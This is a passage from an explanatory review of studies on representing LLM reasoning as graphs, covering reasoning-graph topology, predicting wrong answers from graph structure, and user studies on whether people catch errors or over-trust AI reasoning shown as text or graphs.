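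A path counted as matching a human path if both named the same fallacy and their parts had similar meanings. Other paths could be accepted if the study supported every part and three language models judged the path fully relevant and sufficient.

| Model | Claims rejected, with study | Claims rejected, without study | Paths matching the human's | All accepted paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 84.9% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
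| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 82.1% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 76.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

Few paths matched human reasoning, but most of the others were acceptable, so a low match rate doesn't mean that the reasoning is bad. The acceptance rates depend heavily on one author, who rechecked the parts that an automatic procedure had found unsupported and knew which model had written them. For Qwen, the recheck raised the non-matching paths that counted as supported from 49.6% to 81.1% of all paths. Without it, at most 59.8% of Qwen's paths could have been accepted.

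All three models rejected more of the false claims without a study to read than with one. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, and a model that rejected every claim would score 100% on this measure. Still, the models could often reach the verdict from memory, so a sound path from the study to the verdict may justify the verdict without being how the model reached it.

### Measuring the shape of reasoning

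Other researchers measure only how the steps connect. Suppose a model makes a plan, considers the electrode surface, considers lithium, returns to the surface and concludes:

plan → surface → lithium → surface → conclusion

The graph has four nodes, because both visits to the surface go to the same node.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visit frequency | A node's share of all visits | Surface: 2 of 5, or 40% |
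| In-degree and out-degree | Arrows entering and leaving a node | Surface: 2 and 2 |
| Degree | Number of other nodes directly connected to a node | Surface: 3 |
| Cycle | A return to a node after visiting another | One, at surface |
| Diameter | The longest of the shortest routes between nodes | 2, if each arrow has length 1 |
| Betweenness | Share of ordered pairs of other nodes whose shortest route runs through a node | Surface: 3 of 6, or 0.5 |
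| Modularity | How far the graph splits into groups with many links inside and few between | Two triangles joined by one link: 0.36 |
| Small-world index | Clustering relative to a random graph, divided by average route length relative to a random graph | Twice the clustering, same route length: 2 |

Clustering here means how often a node's neighbours also connect to each other.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, used some of these measures to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. They averaged the model's hidden states over each line of its output and grouped the averages into 200 clusters, which became the nodes, so no annotator had to read the text. Each arrow's length was the distance between two cluster centres. The diameter therefore measures how far apart the visited states are, rather than the number of steps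 between them.

The reasoning model's graphs contained cycles on 61% of grade-school problems, compared with 13% for the original model, and on 93% of 2024 AIME mathematics contest problems, compared with 33%. Its graphs also had larger diameters and a small-world index about six times as high. However, the average index values were below 1, the usual threshold for a small-world network.

Longer output could explain much of this. A model that picked among 200 nodes at random would make a cycle about 16% of the time in 10 steps and more than 99% of the time in 50. Reasoning models write far more steps, so they would make more cycles even if they never usefully returned to an earlier idea. Comparing outputs of equal length would separate the effect of length from the effect of usefully returning to earlier ideas.

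Cycles also aren't always useful. A 14-billion-parameter model had cycles on every AIME problem but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter one. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that some of the smaller model's cycles came from switching between languages and repeating itself. They also found that better training data produced larger diameters, but accuracy on AIME rose only from 50.0% to 56.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

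*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026) examines how training changes these graphs by comparing base models with models trained by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both in that order. Each model attempted every mathematics problem 256 times. The researchers sorted the sentences into 2,000 clusters by meaning, using the same clusters for all the models so that the graphs were comparable.

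Researchers ranked the nodes from most to least visited and measured how quickly the visits fell off. Reinforcement learning made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, so a few steps became hubs, while fine-tuning reduced the steepness to about a third of its original value. Degree and betweenness changed in the same way. The base models' graphs were highly modular, with few links between groups of steps, and fine-tuning weakened those divisions.

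The researchers also grouped similar solutions and counted the groups. These are the averages per AIME 2024 problem for the models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Distinct correct solutions | Distinct wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 22.2 | 82.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 |

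Matsutani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning increases the number of distinct correct solutions a model produces, while reinforcement learning reduces the number of distinct incorrect ones, which would explain why developers often use them in that order. Some of the drop in incorrect solutions reflects fewer wrong attempts. The models also learned from different data, so the training method may not account for every difference. But if reinforcement learning sends many attempts through the same few steps, an error in one of those steps could affect them all, so an auditor should put less trust in repeated attempts that agree.

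### Predicting a wrong answer from the graph

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar et al., 2026) tested whether a graph's shape can predict a wrong answer. The researchers used reasoning about graduate-level science questions from three open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. A program split the text into steps at words such as "therefore" and "however". Llama-3.1-8B then labeled the relation between every pair of steps, such as the earlier one supporting the later one, supplying background for it or repeating it. One model's traces averaged 62 steps, and a trace of that length has 1,891 pairs. After merging repeated steps, the researchers trained a small neural network to predict from the graph, without the text, whether the final answer was correct.

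| Model that wrote the reasoning | Prediction from length alone | From an earlier tree-based method | From the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

Using the graph along with length improved prediction by 3.4 to 7.8 percentage points over length alone. This gain is too small for an auditor to trust a single answer, but the graph helps in choosing among several. On 600 questions from a broader test, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 43.2% correct. Picking the attempt with the best-looking graph out of five raised this to 54.5%, compared with 50.8% when a model scored the text of each attempt. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 68.3%.

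For correct answers, the prediction relied most on the first 20–25% of steps, which mainly set out the problem and planned the work. For wrong answers, it relied more on middle steps with a high in-degree, where the model combined many earlier lines of reasoning. In the battery example, a plan that leads to separate steps about the surface, lithium and cost has an out-degree of 3, and a conclusion drawn from all three has an in-degree of 3.

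Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers built the graphs. Before the merging, arrows can run only from earlier steps to later ones, so the first of 62 steps can have up to 61 outgoing arrows and the last can have none. The difference between right and wrong answers is still informative. But Banfi and colleagues warn that it explains their predictor and doesn't show that crowded steps cause errors.

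The graph's shape revealed almost nothing about false content. A similar network identified about two-thirds of redundant steps but only 8% of steps that contained a hallucination, such as an unsupported claim or a wrong calculation. This makes sense because changing "stabilises" to "damages" can make a step false without changing any of the graph's arrows.

### Does the annotator impose the order?

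When a language model draws the arrows in a reasoning graph, it may connect two steps even though neither led to the other. The required format can encourage this. For example, if GPT-5 decided that a health claim was false and then looked for reasons, it would still arrange its explanation as a path from the claim to a fallacy.

Agreement with human annotators partly answers this objection. Ghafoor and colleagues had a person independently draw graphs for 84 of the explanations and report that these aligned strongly with GPT-5's. Banfi and colleagues had an author, an outside participant and the model Claude Fable label 95 pairs of steps without seeing Llama's labels. Llama matched the majority on 85.3% of the pairs (kappa 0.82), so other readers would draw most of its arrows.

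That check also included 19 pairs that Llama had left unconnected, and the majority found a relation in three of them. The sample is tiny and comes from only three traces. But if Llama left 1,000 of the 1,891 pairs in an average trace unconnected and missed relations in the same share of them, the graph would lack about 160 arrows.

More human agreement wouldn't settle the objection, because people and language models read the same text. The word "therefore" can lead both to draw an arrow, whether or not the model that wrote the text used the earlier step to produce the later one. Researchers could measure this tendency by mixing steps from unrelated traces and counting how many arrows an annotator still draws.

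In the study of AI scientists, an annotator that invented connections would link hypotheses to unrelated tests and make the agents look better than they are. The true share of traces with untested claims would then be higher than 53%. An overcautious annotator would miss real connections, so the true share would be lower, and Claude's instructions favoured caution.

### A graph of features inside GPT-2

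A graph of a model's internal features can be drawn without interpreting the model's prose. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz, 2026) builds such graphs for GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. It uses 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests.

For each question, the researchers averaged the hidden states in the language model's twelfth layer. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of numbers using a few active features, then reduced the average to 13 active features out of 256. The researchers took the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model to predict each one from the others, with a penalty to prevent cycles in the graph. The linear model's weights became the graph's arrows.

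To test the graphs, they set a feature to zero and measured the average change in the features it points to. They did this for 20 features with many outgoing arrows and compared each with a feature chosen at random:

fidelity score = average of min(effect of chosen feature / effect of random feature, 10)

The score was 5.65 for features chosen with the graph, 3.38 for the features whose activity varied most, and 1.03 for features chosen at random.

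The published formula calculates the effects in the fitted linear model, so this isn't an intervention on GPT-2, although it looks like one. A feature with many arrows will have a larger effect in that model than one with few or none, whether or not the arrows match anything in GPT-2. The arrows also can't describe direct causes within one pass through the network, because GPT-2 computes all the layer 12 features from earlier layers, so none of these features can influence another.

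The comparison with random features inflates the score too. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero. The formula replaces a zero with 0.001, so a chosen feature with an effect of 0.02 gets a ratio of 20, which the cap reduces to 10. If half the ratios hit the cap, the other half need to average only 1.3 to produce a score of 5.65. Meherab and colleagues call their score a lower bound because of the cap, but they suggest comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows, which would be fairer.

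They acknowledge that the method may not scale to larger models and that a linear model simplifies what a network does. GPT-2 is also small and old, and the graphs come from how it processes questions, not from reasoning it wrote. The published graphs label nodes with numbers such as C18 instead of names, so an auditor couldn't tell what an arrow means. A stronger test would set a feature to zero inside GPT-2 itself, run the remaining layers, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

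## Can people find errors in a graph?

People may misunderstand a graph even when its nodes have readable names, and the same goes for written reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers could tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning had influenced a later one.

To find the correct answers, the researchers had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, write out their reasoning on 15 grade-school maths problems. They then chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept everything else and had the model write the target again. They switched off random sampling, so any change came from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence if the rating was 2 or less,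 and as not dependent if it was 8 or more.

Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions. Each question marked four sentences that came before a target sentence. Only one of the four affected the target, and readers were given a hint of how the target would begin without that one. Guessing would score 25%. The readers averaged 29%, the best reader scored 48%, and taking longer didn't help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

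In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". The sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a tempting wrong answer. Deleting it changed nothing because the model could still read the number in the problem.

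The test is therefore harsh on a reader who chose the restatement. That reader had understood the arithmetic, and the deletion changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its calculation. Still, the reader would be wrong about how the model produced its text. Readers scored 20.9% on Qwen's reasoning, worse than guessing, so their assumptions led them away from the right sentence. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's.

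A graph shows its links explicitly, so readers don't have to infer them from prose. They can't tell by reading the graph whether the model used those links, but they can check whether the steps are right.

### Text, program and graph compared

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 undergraduates ten solutions each to grade-school maths problems. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and point out any faulty step.

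Each student worked with one of four formats. The baseline was plain text. The interactive text had coloured variables, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps. The program and the graph also had these features. The program showed each step as a line of simplified code, and the graph showed quantities as nodes and operations as edges.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average seconds per solution |
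|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Interactive text alone accounts for 7.1 of the graph's 12.1-point lead in verdicts, so the colours and buttons may have helped more than the nodes and edges.

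The verdicts are also a weak measure because 90% of the solutions were wrong, so a student who called every one wrong would have outscored the graph group. Zhou and colleagues chose this mix to cover nine kinds of error without tiring the students. The faulty step is harder to guess, so the rise from 66.1% to 85.2% in identifying it is better evidence.

The graph group was about seven seconds faster than the plain-text group, but the difference in time between any two formats was not statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues do report a significant overall difference, but their test statistic, 13.12, is identical to the ones for verdicts and for identifying faulty steps. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same value, so this looks like a copying error.

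### When the model's answer is wrong

In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 204 adults recruited online. GPT-5.4 wrote an argument for an answer to each puzzle, and participants saw it either as organised text or as a graph. In the graph, each node held a short statement, often a triple, and coloured edges marked support or objection. Readers could collapse branches or hover over a node to see the full sentence. Both versions came from the same argument, so the comparison isolates the effect of format better than Zhou and colleagues' does.

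About half the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. The others solved visual puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Each person did 15 puzzles, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's argument. In five of the 15, the AI argued for a wrong answer.

The table gives the change in percentage points when participants saw a graph instead of text. The approximate figures are derived from coefficients published by Wang and colleagues, who don't list those changes as significant.

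| Outcome | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong AI answer | −14.4 | about +11 |
| Replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right AI answer | about +3 | +18.6 |
| Accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones, overall | about +3 | −16.5 |

On verbal puzzles, graphs did help when the model was wrong. The benefit came from the hard questions, where participants followed wrong answers 19.9 points less often, and was concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking. But decisions improved by only about three points overall, because most of the model's answers were right and participants rejected slightly more of those too.

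On visual puzzles, participants made worse decisions with graphs, even on easy questions. They had to compare statements about shapes with the picture, and the graph didn't show which parts of the picture were relevant. The clearest change was that they rejected more right answers. They seem to have become worse at judging the arguments in general, perhaps because they spent 28 seconds on each puzzle instead of 37. Wang and colleagues conclude that the graphs gave flawed reasoning unwarranted credibility, but that would lead people to accept more wrong answers, not to reject right ones.

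Participants found graphs less satisfying than text on verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and more satisfying on visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. Self-reports are therefore a poor substitute for counting errors. The survey didn't measure participants' confidence in their decisions. *ReTrace* (2025) reports that visualised reasoning made users more confident in their understanding, but this doesn't show whether they understood the reasoning better.

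### Visible and hidden errors

Some errors change the shape of a graph, while others leave it looking exactly as it should. The table uses the battery example.

| Error | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing link | "Additive" and "capacity loss" are both nodes, but no path joins them | Tracing the path |
| Reversed arrow | "Electrode surface, stabilises, additive" | Reading the edge, with some knowledge of batteries |
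| Loop | Surface damage causes capacity loss, which causes surface damage | Tracing the path, then deciding whether the feedback is real |
| False but plausible edge | "Additive, stabilises, electrode surface", when it actually attacks the surface | Evidence from outside the graph |
| Omitted condition | The same edge, when it holds only below 40 °C | The original source or an experiment |
| Missing rival explanation | The cells with the additive also ran cooler, which could explain the result | Thinking of a cause that no node represents |

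A program can find missing links and loops, though a loop isn't always a mistake. In a graph of an argument, a loop means that a claim supports itself, but in a causal graph it may describe real feedback. Only readers who know which way a relation should run can spot a reversed arrow.

People can't detect the last three errors from the graph's structure. Storing a source passage with each edge can help them find a false edge or an omitted condition.

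We can learn little about these hidden errors from the puzzle studies. Wang and colleagues examined 60 graphs that supported wrong answers. Half had a wrong conclusion based on sound evidence, 43% contained false evidence and 17% left out a necessary fact. A puzzle solver can catch all of these errors by comparing the graph with the question, which contains every relevant fact, but a chemist has no complete list of facts to check against. Wang and colleagues don't report which kinds of error participants caught, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single kind.

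A missing rival explanation is especially hard to notice because a graph built to support an answer gives readers no reason to look for one. One remedy is to show the case against the answer too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with prose explanations on five groups of 25 people. The participants, who had finished high school, judged AI answers to difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems that most of them couldn't solve themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. These figures follow from the published accuracy and recall.

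| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the six-point difference from people who were shown nothing could easily be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues also describe full reasoning as persuasive but not informative, which seems too strong. Showing full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only two, and overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides.

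### Trust in a graph that looks right

Even people who work with knowledge graphs can trust them too much. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 practitioners use LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn questions into formal database queries. LinkQ draws each query as a small graph so that users can check it. Eight participants rated themselves experts on knowledge graphs. The researchers warned everyone that LinkQ makes mistakes and included questions it usually gets wrong.

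Participants often believed the wrong answers anyway. The experts tended to trust an answer if the query graph matched the query they would have written, and one was certain of the answer before running the query. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, a participant reasoned that Chrome probably has none because it is well supported. Half of the participants followed links to the sources, but four accepted answers without checking.

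The study shows that experts can over-trust a graph, but not how often they do. It had no comparison group without the drawings, and Li and colleagues blame the over-trust even more on another display, a diagram of the stage LinkQ had reached. Users liked this diagram best, but it contains no evidence about whether an answer is right.

*Faithful Path Language Modeling for Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graph* (2023) includes a survey that supports the same conclusion. People generally rated explanations for film recommendations as more transparent and trustworthy when the explanations followed a path through a graph, even if the path contained errors. A false edge can therefore seem more credible because it is part of a path.

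But detailed evidence doesn't always increase trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit AI-written text about four papers on Mars exploration. One interface gave ordinary source citations, while a second matched each claim with evidence from the papers and listed relevant claims the AI had left out. With the second interface, trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but participants kept just as much of its text and were about equally confident in their edits.

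Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe this as a gap between trust and behaviour. Many participants blamed the time limit of about 20 minutes, and they found the new interface harder to use. The measure of reliance is crude, though, because it counts changed words. Someone who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would get the same score as someone who checked nothing.

These results and the fall in over-trust on verbal puzzles suggest that a graph's effect on trust depends partly on what readers can compare it with. Puzzle solvers could compare the graph with the clues. LinkQ's users could see that a query looked sensible, but they couldn't tell from that whether its result was true.

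### Scientists and larger graphs

Most of the graphs in these experiments were small. Zhou and colleagues' solutions had at most seven steps, and Wang and colleagues limited the number of nodes after people in their design sessions complained about clutter. One participant suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes each. The 12-node materiomics graph would fit within that limit, but Ganguly and colleagues' 635-edge diffusion graph would not. Students needed about 58 seconds for a graph with four to seven steps, or roughly 10 seconds per step. At that rate, checking 635 edges would take nearly two hours, even if crossing lines didn't slow the reader.

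People can probably find errors in a graph. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws long reasoning texts as linked steps and marks likely errors in red. Sixteen people tried it on two cases, one with 97 steps. They rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but one complained that with many crossing lines "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Chen and colleagues didn't measure how many errors people found or compare the display with plain text.

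Automatic marking could reduce how much readers have to check, but ReasonDiag's marks are unreliable. In a separate test on 13 texts, it missed 20% of the faulty sentences, and 69% of the sentences it marked were not faulty.

Domain experts have judged predictions from a scientific graph in at least one small study. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* describes TxGNN, a neural network (not a language model) that uses a medical knowledge graph to predict which existing drugs might treat a disease. It explains its predictions with paths of several hops. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists judged 16 predictions, 12 of which were accurate. When the experts saw the paths, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide.

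This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so accepting all of them would score 75%. Accuracy can't have started above about 68%, or a 46% rise would have taken it past 100%. So unless the mix of predictions differed between the two conditions, the experts without paths did worse than someone who accepted everything. The paths may have improved the experts' judgment, or they may only have made them more willing to accept predictions that were mostly right. With only four wrong predictions, the study provides little evidence about how well the paths help experts reject false ones.

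*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* adds that such a study is evidence that the paths are useful for interpretation, but not laboratory confirmation that they are correct. None of these studies planted errors in a scientific graph and timed experts searching for them.
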